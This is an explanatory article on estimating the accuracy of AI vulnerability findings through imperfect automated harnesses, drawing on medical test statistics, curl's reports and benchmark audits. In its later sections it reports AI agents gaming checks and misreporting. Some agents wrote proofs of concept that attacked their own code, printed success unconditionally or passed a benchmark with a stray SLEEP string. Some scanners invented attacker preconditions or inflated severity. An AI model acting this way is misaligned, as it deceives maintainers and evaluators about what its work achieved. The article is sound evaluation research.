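# Estimating the accuracy of AI vulnerability findings when the checks are imperfect

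## Findings, harnesses and the measures of accuracy

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash the program or run their own code. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Since 2024, people have also used large language models to look for them. A finding is a model's unchecked claim that a particular piece of code contains a vulnerability. The quality of findings varies widely. *SoK*, a survey of the published evidence by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), gives confirmed shares that range from about 5% of the reports sent in 2025 to curl, a tool for transferring data, to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

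Wrong findings burden software maintainers because prompting a model to find a "problem" takes little effort, while answering the resulting report is slow work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes this imbalance from the receiving end. Organisations that run models at scale therefore put an automated check, called a harness, between the model and the maintainers. The harness accepts some false findings and rejects some true ones, and these errors carry over into any accuracy figure based on its verdicts. Most of the useful vocabulary for this problem comes from medicine, where it is long-standing because doctors can often score a new test only against an older, fallible one.

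### From claim to patch

In early 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 examine the Firefox browser's code. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has already released, which an attacker may be able to fill with data of their choosing. By Anthropic's account, one researcher reproduced the bug in a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox release, two colleagues confirmed it, and the team filed it in Mozilla's issue tracker with a description and a patch that Claude had written. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked for the rest in bulk, without each one being validated first. Anthropic eventually sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues in Firefox 148.

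Larger programmes use roughly the same process with more tooling. To produce a finding, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, put the target program and its source code in a container with no internet access, give the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It then either answers that there is no bug or produces a bug report and a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script meant to show that the flaw is real.

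A model's findings need a further check even when the model has already run the program. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents, some explicitly told to find fault, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that made a quoting mistake in a command, read its own machine's password file, and took it as evidence against the target. His remedy is to require the model to supply evidence that ordinary, non-AI code can verify. For instance, testers plant an unguessable string on the target server and count a finding only if the agent returns that string. Other harnesses run the PoC and look for a crash.

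"Harness" can also mean the whole system that steers the model and tests its guesses. Mozilla uses the word this way, and so does Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes a system with eight stages from reconnaissance to report. Only the narrower sense, the procedure that accepts or rejects a finding, matters for measuring accuracy.

After the harness reports a finding, human reviewers in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reproduce the issue, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report to the maintainers. The maintainers then judge the finding for themselves and, if they agree, write and release a patch. The maintainers' part takes a lot of work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring of 2026, which shipped 423 security fixes in April alone.

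The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings in open-source software gives an idea of how the numbers shrink along the way. These are the counts for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any triage | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
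| Sent to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and most of the findings that maintainers received had not been through that review. The number of patches is a poor measure of how many findings were real, because patches take time and maintainers have little to spare.

### The two-by-two table

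Every finding that reaches a harness is either true or false, and the harness either accepts or rejects it. That makes four outcomes, with a letter for the number of findings in each:

| | Finding is true | Finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| Harness accepts | *a* | *b* (false acceptances) |
| Harness rejects | *c* (false rejections) | *d* |

Harness sensitivity is the share of true findings that the harness accepts, *a* / (*a* + *c*). Harness specificity is the share of false findings that it rejects, *d* / (*b* + *d*). Each measure uses only one column, so neither depends directly on how many of the incoming findings are true.

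Precision, the share of findings that are true, does depend on it, and has two versions. Raw precision is the share of all the model's claims that are true, (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). Accepted precision is the share of claims accepted by the harness that are true, *a* / (*a* + *b*). A developer who reports that "90% of findings were real" could mean either, and the two can differ greatly.

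Recall is the share of all vulnerabilities in the code that the model or pipeline finds. Calculating it requires *m*, the number of vulnerabilities the model never flagged, which is not in the table. The model's recall is (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *c* + *m*). The pipeline's recall counts only findings that survive the harness, so it is *a* / (*a* + *c* + *m*), which equals the model's recall multiplied by harness sensitivity. A harness can therefore never raise recall. In real software *m* is unknown, which is why Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision.

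These formulas also assume that each true finding is a different vulnerability. Models often report the same bug several times, so pipelines have to merge duplicates before computing recall, and merging them is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals on the dashboard fell in November 2026 because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

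Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute for these measures. If one place in a thousand is vulnerable, a model that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a less extreme case, a detection model with a reported accuracy above 60% that missed 70% of the vulnerable code. Precision is also misleading when the test set contains no safe code. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) used a test set of only vulnerable functions, so false alarms were impossible and precision was necessarily 100%, as the paper notes.

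In medicine, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls the test under evaluation the index test and the benchmark the reference standard. A reference standard that never errs is a gold standard. Both tests try to detect the target condition, usually a disease. For findings, the target condition is being a real vulnerability, which is harder to define than it looks. Precision is called positive predictive value in medicine.

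A harness can serve as either the index test or the reference standard. If a laboratory counts how many of a model's findings the harness accepts and publishes the result as the model's accuracy, the model is the index test and the harness is the reference standard. The harness becomes the index test when human experts re-examine a batch of findings to see how often it was right, with their verdict as the reference standard. Failing to keep these roles separate causes much confusion, because the harness's error rate is easily mistaken for the model's.

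A test can have high sensitivity and still be of little use, as a medical example shows. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) uses a study of 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy, and treats the biopsy result as the truth. The biopsy found significant cancer in 499 men. A measure based on a blood test flagged 489 of them, a sensitivity of 98%. But it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without significant cancer, so its specificity was 16%. Of the men it flagged, 26% had significant cancer, compared with 23% of all the men in the study. A harness with the same sensitivity and specificity would keep almost all true findings, but it would reject so few false ones that it would hardly be worth running.

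### Why rare vulnerabilities make precision low

That 23% is a base rate (called prevalence in medicine), the share of true cases among everything tested. When the base rate is low, most positive results are false alarms even if the test is good, and people reliably fail to expect this. Dolan-Gavitt quizzed his audience about a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson (1999) made the same point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which argued that the false alarm rate is what limits a system for detecting intruders.

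Suppose a codebase has 100,000 sites (places where a vulnerability could be), and 100 of them are vulnerable. A model flags 90% of the vulnerable sites and 1% of the others. A harness with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity then checks every finding. The numbers are invented, and the percentages are averages.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code sites | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
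| Flagged by the model | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Accepted by the harness | 85.5 | 49.95 | 63% |

The model wrongly flags only one harmless site in a hundred, but there are so many harmless sites that raw precision is 8%. The harness raises precision to 63%, but it also rejects 4.5 real vulnerabilities, which lowers recall from 90% to 85.5%.

The same result follows from a formula that Monaghan and colleagues give for positive predictive value. Write *Se* and *Sp* for harness sensitivity and specificity, and *p* for the base rate among the findings that the harness sees, which is the model's raw precision:

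accepted precision = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.083 and both error rates at 5%, this gives 0.63. The formula makes it easy to see which improvements pay. Raise harness sensitivity from 95% to 99% and accepted precision barely moves, from 63% to 64%. Raise specificity to 99% instead and it jumps to 90%. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, found the same pattern in tests for tropical diseases that are close to elimination: when infection is rare, specificity determines how far one can trust a positive result, and sensitivity has little influence on it. (Sensitivity still matters for recall, of course.)

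Precision depends on the code as well as the tools. When the same model and harness run on a cleaner codebase, with 10 vulnerable sites in 100,000, raw precision falls to 0.9% and accepted precision to 15%. A precision figure from one project therefore can't simply be applied to another, even when the error rates are the same.

Running a second test on the positives of the first is standard practice in medicine. *Effectiveness of strategies to increase the validity of findings from association studies* gives HIV testing as an example, and notes that at a base rate of about one in a thousand, even a good test has a predictive value below 10% on its own. Gass describes the usual order as a very sensitive test first, to catch nearly everyone who might be infected, and a very specific one second. Cloudflare's pipeline follows the same order. Its engineers tune the search to over-report so that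 it misses less, and later stages remove the noise.

For two tests in a row, Gass multiplies the sensitivities, which here gives 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. She stresses that this rule assumes the tests err independently. The multiplication is always correct if the 95% harness sensitivity was measured on this model's own true findings, but it can be wrong if the figure came from other bugs, since the vulnerabilities a model is good at finding may be unusually easy or hard for the harness to confirm.

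The example also assumes knowledge that nobody has in practice. An observer of this pipeline would see 1,089 findings, of which the harness accepted about 135 and rejected about 954. If the observer treated the harness as a gold standard, they would report 135 vulnerabilities in a codebase that contains 100, and would estimate the model's raw precision at 12% when it is 8%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the same habit in medicine, where researchers assume that the reference standard is always right and attribute every disagreement to errors in the index test, although perfect reference standards are rare.

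The other difficulty is that people check only some of the findings. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues treat this separately from errors in the reference standard, because it distorts results even when the reference standard is perfect. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966, and the programme gives priority to those of high and critical severity. The problem is worse for rejected findings, since nobody checks for false rejections if the pipeline sends people only what the harness accepted. In the example, a reviewer would have to read about 210 rejected findings, on average, to find one real vulnerability.

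## What counts as a true finding

The two-by-two table sorts findings into true and false, but it leaves open what a finding has to be in order to count as true. On 5 November 2026 the maintainers of curl received an automated email from OSS Scanner, a service with which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up for it. The email announced 45 security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg is curl's lead developer, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

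| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all of low severity) | 5 |
| "Just a bug" | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The precision of this batch is 11% if a true finding means a vulnerability, and 91% (41 of 45) if it means a real fault in the code. Both figures come from the same people reading the same reports, and they differ because they use different target conditions. Stenberg thinks the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

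### Five target conditions and some hard cases

At least five conditions are plausible, and people often switch between them without noticing.

| Target condition | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Reproducible fault | The program misbehaves, and other people can make it do so again |
| Vulnerability under the project's threat model | The fault gives an attacker something the project undertakes to prevent |
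| The vulnerability named in a task | The fault is one particular, known flaw |
| Exploitable vulnerability | An attacker can put the fault to use |
| Vulnerability the maintainer will fix | The report leads to a patch |

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they control and what the software has to protect. *not a security issue* (2026) shows why this matters with an AI scan of curl. The scanner found that the command-line tool calls the same function again for each part of a web form, with no limit. It then wrote a 150,000-line configuration file, ran curl on it, and got a stack overflow, meaning the program ran out of the memory set aside for nested function calls. Anyone can reproduce the crash, but an attacker can use it only by getting someone to run curl with the attacker's configuration or arguments. Curl's disclosure policy excludes such cases because that attacker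 could just as well have the victim run a command that wipes the machine. The scanner had read the policy and filed the crash as an ordinary bug.

PostgreSQL, a database server, had a fault of the same type. Anthropic lists it as high severity and says it has received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A series of connection requests sent before login triggers the fault, so anyone who can reach the server can cause it. A harness that watches for crashes would record much the same event in both programs, even though they differ in who can cause it.

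curl's policy excludes a good deal else that crashes perfectly well: test code, experimental features that are off by default, and failures that occur only when an application uses the library in undocumented ways. Even a malicious server that can crash curl, and do nothing worse, usually doesn't count, since such a server can already stall a transfer forever. Other projects draw the line elsewhere. Some of the exclusions also need judgement. A small memory leak is not a security problem but a large one can be, and the policy concedes that people may argue about which is which.

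Models sometimes invent the attacker that a vulnerability requires. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes reports that ignore a library's threat model and invent preconditions, such as hostile input to a function whose documentation assumes trusted input. A PoC built this way may trigger a crash every time it runs, even though no real attacker could do what it does.

The third condition is common in benchmarks, where the task is often to reproduce one known vulnerability. A model that triggers a different but equally real vulnerability fails that task.

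Exploitability looks like a firmer standard, but it depends on where the exploit has to work. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner reported a use-after-free in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol. Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and it can let a malicious server run code on the victim's machine. The victim has to be uploading roughly 135 kilobytes to that server, however, the attacker's code has to fit in about 23 bytes, and memory has to be laid out in a pattern that differs from one Linux distribution to the next. Stenberg expects that most attempts would only cause a crash. The finding is exploitable if one working demonstration is enough, and hardly so if the attack has to work reliably against strangers. (curl rates it high, one step below critical.)

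A stricter test would be whether attackers have used a flaw. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers have used 2 of them. This count gives some indication of the danger to users so far, but it is nearly useless for measuring whether the findings were true, because it depends on what attackers chose to do and how quickly people installed patches.

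The fifth condition, that the maintainer will fix the flaw, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a vulnerability, although patches are easy to count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, recommends judging scanners by their fix rate and reports 80% for his own small scanning project, which had 120 findings. But curl's policy is to fix all known bugs, so under this condition most of the 36 "just a bug" reports would count as true. Under the same policy, curl closes low- and medium-severity reports without action if they affect only releases more than three years old, even if the flaw is real. Garrity (2026), in an earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

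### The curl cases

Six months before the 45 reports, curl received a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview had scanned the code for the project, and the AI system had confirmed each candidate itself by checking the source again. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's security team spent some hours on the five and found one low-severity vulnerability and one that was just a bug. The team classed the other three as false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

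That is a precision of 20%, but the sample is far too small to show much about the model. The rest of the report is more informative. It also described bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, about twenty bugs in all, and Stenberg saw "barely any false positives" among them. The model was evidently better at finding faulty code than at identifying which faults mattered for security, and the November batch shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Between that report and the November batch, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) described AI-assisted reports to curl in general as typically accurate, pointing out "actual problems, and sometimes vulnerabilities".

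VulnCheck published a count before curl had finished with the November reports. Of the 34 reports then public, curl had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were waiting. VulnCheck cited this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's accuracy figures. The 34 were apparently part of the same 45, which Stenberg was filing one by one over several days. If so, at least 15 of the 19 rejected reports described real bugs, since only four reports in the final tally did not. The confirmed count also fell from six to five, so either curl reversed one confirmation or the two counts covered slightly different sets.

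Stenberg says that curl has been gradually raising the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, and now classes far-fetched cases as plain bugs more often than it used to. The same batch might therefore have scored higher in the spring. He mentions the change as one thing to keep in mind when reading the 11%, which is below the 2026 average for vulnerability reports to curl.

### What Anthropic's "true positive rate" measures

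The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard is its "true positive rate". Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the outside firm judged it real, even if someone had already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it lies outside the threat model or in code that isn't normally reachable. Anthropic calls these findings real vulnerabilities, but in practice the definition is closer to "reproducible fault" than to "vulnerability under the project's threat model". The stack overflow in curl's form handling could count as a true positive under this definition.

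Anthropic's reason is that the firms give their verdicts first, while maintainers can judge a finding only after they receive the report. It also warns that a firm may mislabel a finding, and calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact. It considers patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

VulnCheck finds it suspicious that the rate rose from 90.8% when Anthropic first published its ledger in May to 94.2% in November. Yet between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650, and the number withdrawn rose from 245 to 419. VulnCheck suspects that the rate is never updated to reflect these outcomes.

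Cornelißen replies that the definition is on the dashboard, where duplicates and "won't fix" cases count as valid and the rate covers only what the firms reviewed. VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates as bugs that other people found first while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. According to Anthropic's glossary, a ledger entry marked as a duplicate repeats another of Anthropic's own findings, whereas one that repeats an issue already known elsewhere is marked "withdrawn". The confusion is understandable, since the glossary also mentions a separate "duplicate" verdict that does mean the issue was already known.

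At worst, duplicates and withdrawals would lower the rate from 94% to 83%. If all 419 withdrawn findings were among the 6,009 that the firms confirmed, and every one was false, the rate would be 5,590 out of 6,376, or 88%. If instead 1,650 of the confirmed findings were duplicates, removing them from both the confirmed and the reviewed totals would leave 4,359 out of 4,726, or 92%. With both adjustments, the rate is 3,940 out of 4,726, or 83%. These are worst cases because many ledger entries never went through a firm, and because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details creates a new one. Only a change of target condition, not duplicates or withdrawals, could bring the rate down to something like curl's 11%.

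Cornelißen's reply settles what the number means, but a maintainer deciding whether to read the next report probably wants a different number. VulnCheck has a stronger case for setting the rate beside curl's verdicts, although the two are not directly comparable because Anthropic sends the firms its most serious findings first, while OSS Scanner had itself rated 44 of curl's 45 as low. The mismatch may become more common. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human validation as the bottleneck, and whenever unreviewed reports go straight to a project, the maintainers replace the firms as the reference standard and apply their own target condition.

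### Severity as part of the condition

Many claims about AI findings include a severity threshold, as in "thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". The threshold is then part of the target condition, so a real but minor finding counts as false. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings its model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were valid, and reviewers rated 1,094 of the valid ones (62.4% of the total) high or critical. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* repeats the count of 1,094.

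Maintainers appear to be stricter still. Garrity found that, among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%. He suspects that the model makes a generic judgement, without instructions from someone who knows how to rate severity. But part of the gap may come from how the entries were selected. The programme prioritises findings that look serious, so a flaw that the model overrated is more likely to reach a maintainer than one it underrated. Maintainers' ratings also exist mostly for flaws on which they published an advisory. The comparison shows that a high rating from the model is weak evidence of a high rating from the maintainer, but it can't show how well the model rates severity across all its findings.

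The curl maintainers lowered the one medium rating to low, and the remaining debate was over whether a flaw deserved "low" or no severity at all. Stenberg writes that the project considered dismissing all low-severity issues. It decided against this because the CVE system has an appeals process, and another body would issue the entry if curl refused. Whether a flaw has a CVE therefore depends partly on who decides.

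### Reports, crashes and root causes

Precision also depends on whether the unit counted is a report, a crash or a root cause. A report is one submission. A crash is one observed failure, usually identified by the line of code where the program stopped. A root cause is the mistake a programmer has to correct. Anthropic's dashboard counts any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis as a candidate, which mixes crashes with a looser unit.

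These units don't correspond one to one. A single mistake can crash a program in several places, and different mistakes can cause crashes in the same place. One finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, is titled as a heap overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc, a file in the tool that detects memory errors. Unrelated bugs in any program tested with that tool can cause crashes at the same line, so merging findings by crash location would count them as one. A single finding can also cover more than one fault, as with a FreeBSD finding that has two separate faults in its title and two CVEs.

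Deduplication, the merging of repeats, can raise or lower precision. Suppose a model files 100 reports, of which 60 are true and 40 are false, so precision is 60%. The 60 true reports describe only 20 distinct vulnerabilities. If the 40 false reports are all different, there are 60 distinct claims, 20 of them true, and precision drops to 33%. If the false reports instead repeat 10 misreadings of the code, there are 30 distinct claims, and precision rises to 67%.

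In general, let *T* and *F* be the numbers of true and false reports, and let *r* and *s* be the average number of reports per distinct true claim and per distinct false claim. Then

precision after deduplication = (*T* / *r*) / (*T* / *r* + *F* / *s*)

This equals the original precision only if *r* and *s* are the same. They probably differ in practice, if only because people have little reason to check whether two rejected reports rest on the same misunderstanding. If a team merges duplicate true findings but not duplicate false ones, *s* is fixed at 1 and the published precision is too low. If a team merges nothing and its model keeps rediscovering one easy bug, the published precision is too high because each repeat counts as another success.

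### Why statistics can't repair the wrong question

A harness errs when it gives the wrong result for the property it tests. It might reject a working PoC because the test machine was slow, or accept a crash that came from a broken installation. Better engineering reduces such errors. A harness can also give the right result for a property other than the one the user wanted to check, and no improvement in crash detection will fix that.

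Suppose a harness ran all 45 of the curl reports from November, accepted the 41 that described real bugs and rejected the other four. If the target condition is a real bug, its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. If the target condition is a vulnerability under curl's threat model, the same harness still has a sensitivity of 100%, because it accepted all five vulnerabilities, but its specificity is 10%, because it rejected only four of the 40 reports that were not vulnerabilities.

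A statistical correction uses the harness's verdicts and error rates to estimate the share of findings that are true. The error rates usually come from a sample that experts have checked. If those experts were asked whether each bug was real, they would find no errors in the harness's verdicts, and the correction would return 91%. A larger sample would make the 91% more certain but would not move it closer to 11%, because the experts and the harness would both be checking whether the bug is real, which isn't the question the user cares about.

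Someone could instead ask curl's maintainers and obtain the 10% specificity. The correction would then give the right answer for this batch, but only because the maintainers had already supplied that answer. The 10% would not carry over to the next project, because it reflects curl's policy and the kinds of fault the scanner happened to find. The same harness could have a quite different specificity on PostgreSQL, where strangers can reach more of the code. A harness that accepts all five vulnerabilities and 36 of the 40 other reports also provides hardly any information about which reports are vulnerabilities.

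It can help if the check includes whether a bug meets the maintainers' definition of a vulnerability. The scanner in *not a security issue* did this when it compared the stack overflow it had found with curl's list of exclusions. A harness could likewise reject any PoC that needs control of the victim's command line. Neither step guarantees a true finding. OSS Scanner reported its 45 vulnerabilities when curl's exclusions were already public, and 40 of them still failed the maintainers' test.

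## How harnesses err and how often

Even when everyone agrees on the target condition, a harness detects it only indirectly, through something that usually accompanies it, such as a crash, a line of printed text or a leaked secret. Errors arise when one occurs without the other. This happens more often than in the first section's invented example, where the harness had a specificity of 95%. Three audits from 2026 put specificity at 58%, 45% and 23%, although each of those figures has weaknesses.

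### Memory-error detectors

Harnesses for C and C++ programs usually run the PoC on a build that contains a sanitizer, which is code the compiler inserts to check memory accesses while the program runs. AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, places off-limits areas called red zones around each block of memory and temporarily keeps freed blocks in quarantine. If the program touches either, the sanitizer reports the type of error and where in the code it occurred.

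Sanitizers miss some real errors. *LiteRSan* (2025) notes that a large overflow can jump over the red zone, and that an access through an old pointer passes the check once the program has reused the freed block. Sanitizers also have bugs. *UBfuzz* (2024) describes one in the GCC compiler that left out the check on an overflowing write when the compiler optimised the code. A harness that looks only for memory errors will also reject every true finding of another kind, such as a way to log in without a password.

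Chance causes further false rejections. Some flaws, such as race conditions, appear only when two parts of a program run in a particular order. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harness that runs each PoC ten times for this reason. If a PoC triggers its flaw with probability *q* on each run, *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 20%, a single run misses the flaw 80% of the time, and ten runs all miss it 11% of the time.

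False acceptances mostly come from blaming the wrong code. Fuzzing a library requires a small program, here called a fuzz driver (fuzzing papers also call it a harness), that passes the fuzzer's data to the library's functions. If the driver calls a function in a way the library forbids, the sanitizer reports a real memory error that no user of the library would encounter. When researchers contacted the maintainers of 50 open-source projects for *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), the maintainers' main worry was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many reports whose sanitizer output looked legitimate but came from a faulty driver.

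*FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that between 94% and 99.7% of crashes from three earlier tools were false positives. Automated triage by a language model brought the rate down to 20% for the paper's own system. These figures appear to be shares of reported crashes (one minus precision), so they would fall if the libraries had more bugs to find. The paper attributes 12 of the remaining false positives to the model not finding the library's rules for valid use, and 8 to the model drawing the wrong conclusion from evidence it had. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 true positives and 43 false crashes, a precision of 26%. Many of its drivers called internal functions before the library was ready for them, or with impossible arguments.

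### Success messages

Many vulnerabilities don't cause a crash. A path traversal, for example, lets an attacker read or write files outside the intended folder while the program keeps running normally. For flaws like this, the PoC often tests whether the attack worked and prints a message if it did, and the harness looks only for that message. The weakness is that the same model writes both the attack and the message reporting its success.

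*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such announcements are wrong. The researchers gave coding agents 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects and told them to print the message only after a check had confirmed the attack's effect. The harness accepted a PoC if it ran to completion and printed the message. In most runs, the PoC also had to reach a line of code that an earlier analysis had flagged as the likely danger point. The harness accepted 116 of 338 runs. The researchers then traced the code each accepted PoC had executed and found that only 65 had reached the vulnerable code. The other 51, or 44% of the accepted runs, were false acceptances.

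Some of these PoCs attacked code that the model had written. One was meant to exploit plexus-archiver, a library that unpacks archives. It defined its own unsafe unpacking function, attacked that, and never called the library's. A PoC for Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting services, printed a success message whether or not its check had passed. Another was supposed to inject a command that creates a file, but it created the file through an ordinary, permitted call.

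The extra condition on reaching a line of code seems to have helped. The share of accepted PoCs that were false was 58% without it and 33% with it, although the researchers point out that the two groups of runs also had different prompts. The count of 65 may still be too high, because a PoC can execute vulnerable code without exploiting it. The study did not measure false rejections, since the researchers traced only the PoCs that the harness had accepted.

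Checking for a message from another source is no safer if the attacker can influence that message. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, includes a kind of attack that makes a database pause and infers information from the delay. The benchmark originally checked for this attack by looking for a SLEEP command in the database's log. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that an agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it, and estimates that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 of the benchmark included fixes. Dolan-Gavitt describes a better check for the same attack, in which the agent supplies two requests, one that should cause a one-second pause and one that should cause a five-second pause, and the harness sends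 both and times them.

### Negative controls, patched counterfactuals and the Chen audit

Two additional runs can expose many false signals. One is a negative control, which repeats the run with harmless input. If the signal still appears, it doesn't depend on the attack. The other is a patched counterfactual, which runs the same PoC on the repaired program. If the signal persists, it doesn't come from the repaired vulnerability.

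Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, applied both checks to a published collection of 102 cases from a project that used language models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Each case has a script that builds the vulnerable program and runs the attack, and many of the scripts print their own verdict. Chen wrote down what would count as success for each vulnerability before running all 102 scripts.

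Chen obtained patched-counterfactual verdicts for 30 cases that had produced some signal, and in 20 of them the signal persisted on the patched build. Of 19 negative controls, 7 triggered on harmless input and 9 did not. The other 3 were inconclusive, two because the vulnerability involves no distinction between harmful and harmless input, and one because the program wouldn't build. Excluding those, the failure rate is 7 in 16.

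Treating the patched counterfactual as the reference standard, Chen then scored the scripts' own success messages:

| | Signal disappears on the patched build | Signal persists |
|---|---|---|
| Script prints success | 6 | 11 |
| Script does not | 4 | 9 |

The harness accepted 6 of 10 genuine signals, a sensitivity of 60% (95% confidence interval 31% to 83%), and rejected 9 of 20 false ones, a specificity of 45% (26% to 66%). The intervals are wide, but at the point estimates the harness is almost worthless, because it accepted false signals nearly as often as genuine ones (55% versus 60%). Genuine signals made up 33% of all 30 signals and 35% of the 17 that the harness accepted.

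Chen sorts the errors into three failure modes. In the first, the PoC only simulates the trigger. The real attack on one OpenSSL flaw sends a malformed message during the setup of an encrypted connection, but the PoC called an internal function with an empty pointer, which crashes any version of the library, patched or not. A comment in the PoC reads "simulate vulnerability". In the second, the script counts intended behaviour as the signal. A PoC for a flaw in Rust's standard library contained a deliberate error stop, which the script counted as proof. In the third, the script misses a genuine signal. An attack on the Log4j flaw ran its code on the target, but the script checked for a file that the attack never created.

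The reference standard can also be wrong, both when it rejects a PoC and when it accepts one. For some system libraries, the "patched" build apparently never received the fix, because the package archives for those old Linux releases don't carry it. A signal that persists on such a build can't be used to judge the PoC. Of the ten "genuine" signals, five didn't match the behaviour that the vulnerability's public description calls for, and two more also appeared on harmless input. Only two cases in the whole collection passed all three tests. Chen also found that 58 of the 102 scripts contained a different CVE number from the one on their folder, and at least some of these tested another vulnerability. These results come from one collection, and Chen warns against treating them as an estimate for the field.

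### The CyberGym audit

Chen's audit uses the patched counterfactual as ground truth. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects, uses its harness instead, so the harness's errors directly affect the score. An agent receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The harness accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

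Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked this rule from two sides. They took as the target the defect behind the crash report that accompanies each task, and asked whether the rest of the task's materials fit it. For 338 tasks (22.4%) they did not:

| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed version still contains a defect that fits the description | 205 |
| Description and patch both concern another defect | 110 |
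| Only the description is misleading | 14 |
| Only the patch is unrelated | 9 |

A language model labelled every task twice, and experts settled the 107 disagreements. Reviewers who could not see the labels then examined 90 of the tasks where the two labels agreed, and overturned the label on two of them.

The problem in the first row can cause false rejections. In rawspeed, a library that decodes camera files, the official patch added a missing bounds check to the code for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. A PoC from the model that Ding and Wu tested crashed the vulnerable version in the right place. It also crashed the fixed version, probably through the green branch, so the harness rejected it.

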